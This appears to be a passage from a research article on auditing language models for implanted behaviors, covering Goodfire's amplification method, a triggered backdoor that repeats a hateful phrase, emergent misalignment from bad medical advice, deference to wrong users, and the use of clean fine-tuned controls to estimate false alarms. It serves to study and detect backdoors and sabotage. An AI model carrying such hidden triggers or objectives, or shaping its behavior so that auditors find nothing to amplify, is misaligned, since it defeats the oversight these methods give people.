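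Goodfire tested the method on a diluted form of emergent misalignment. It fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, some of it bad, and asked it an unrelated question about a user's troubles with her husband. When 5% of the advice was bad, 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. A reviewer would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified answers. Many of the flagged answers were merely poor advice, such as always choosing divorce, though one mentioned a gun.

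Amplification also helped with a backdoored model that repeats a hateful phrase whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers contained the phrase, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. The reviewer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the implanted behavior leaks slightly into other prompts. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would not leak at all, leaving nothing to amplify. Lamerton and Roger's models changed very little on ordinary conversations, so they might be harder to expose this way, but neither study tested this.

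Amplification can also reveal the effects of training in which nobody implanted a behavior. Goodfire applied it to a published reinforcement-learning run of OLMo 2 1B. After 5% of the run, the model refused a particular request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 samples taken without amplification. With amplification at α = 20, it complied in 1 of 25. The finished model complied in 1 of 100 samples without amplification, so amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but overstated its size. Goodfire therefore recommends the method for finding behaviors, not for measuring how common they are.

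Goodfire doesn't report rates for two clean runs that differ only in seed, and amplification may also enlarge the differences between such runs. Suppose that, by chance, a token that begins a compliant answer is 1.2 times as likely in one replicate as in the other. Amplification with α = 0.3 increases the token's weight by only another 6%, but α = 20 increases it 38-fold, and the amplified model may then comply with requests that both replicates nearly always refuse. A reviewer who saw only the amplified answers could mistake a difference between seeds for sabotage.

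The remedy is to apply the same α to pairs of clean replicates. Each pair gives two tests because either model can serve as the "after" model. If a new seed makes the first replicate slightly more compliant than the second, amplifying the difference toward the first will produce extra harmful answers, and amplifying it toward the second will produce extra refusals. The reviewer can then check whether the suspect produces more harmful answers than the clean pairs do, or different kinds. Repeated references to one company or politician would be stronger evidence of an implanted disposition than a higher rate of general rudeness, which seed variation could plausibly cause.

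### Clean controls in other audits

Experiments with implanted behaviors often compare altered models with the original. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with implanted behaviors, before using them to test a detection method. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over the ordinary Qwen3-14B also had to exceed 20 points.

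Only 7 of the 13 passed. The behaviors included deferring to users who are wrong, which ordinary assistants also do to some extent. An audit that misses a behavior like this may have had little to find, so a detection rate is more informative if the experimenters first confirm that the model has the behavior. The 20-point margin is probably larger than the seed variation of most measures, but a comparison with only one control model can't confirm this.

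Benign fine-tuned models are a harder test for an auditor than untrained controls, because training has changed them. In *RSI Control* (2026), an AI auditor given each model's main task wrongly flagged 36% of benign fine-tuned models, mostly because it mistook habits from narrow training for implanted properties. Untrained controls wouldn't reveal this kind of error.

Some experiments use the altered model as its own control. *CleanScore* (2026) tests methods for detecting whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training. It trains models on 100 randomly chosen questions from the audited set and keeps another 100 out of the training data. If a lucky seed makes a model better at mathematics in general, its scores on both sets rise, and the difference between them still isolates the effect of training on the questions. Lamerton and Roger's comparison of five politicians follows the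 same logic. An internal control reduces the need for replicates, but only an experimenter who knows what was implanted can be certain of choosing the right one.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses harmless prompts as its control instead. Its method describes a model's activations using features from a panel of reference models, then looks at what those features fail to explain. In two models with three implanted objectives each, the unexplained part pointed to the objective, such as promoting a brand of mousse cake. The features found this way were 5 to 22 times as active on prompts that elicited the objective as on harmless ones. This shows that the features track the objective, but because both sets of prompts went to the same altered models, it doesn't measure how often the method would find an equally striking feature in a clean fine-tuned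 model.

An experiment could answer that question by training several models on ordinary data and several on the same data plus the implanted examples, each with a different seed. Auditors would examine all the models without knowing which were altered. The share of clean models they flag would estimate the false-alarm rate, including the run effect, and the share of altered models they flag would estimate the power.

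Such an experiment needs more clean models than most studies train. If auditors flag none of ten clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models with no false alarms. Training that many is feasible with small models and LoRA, and Domingues and colleagues trained 104 models for their benchmark. For large models, a graded suspicion score would require fewer clean models than a yes-or-no verdict, because even a few give some idea of how widely the scores vary.
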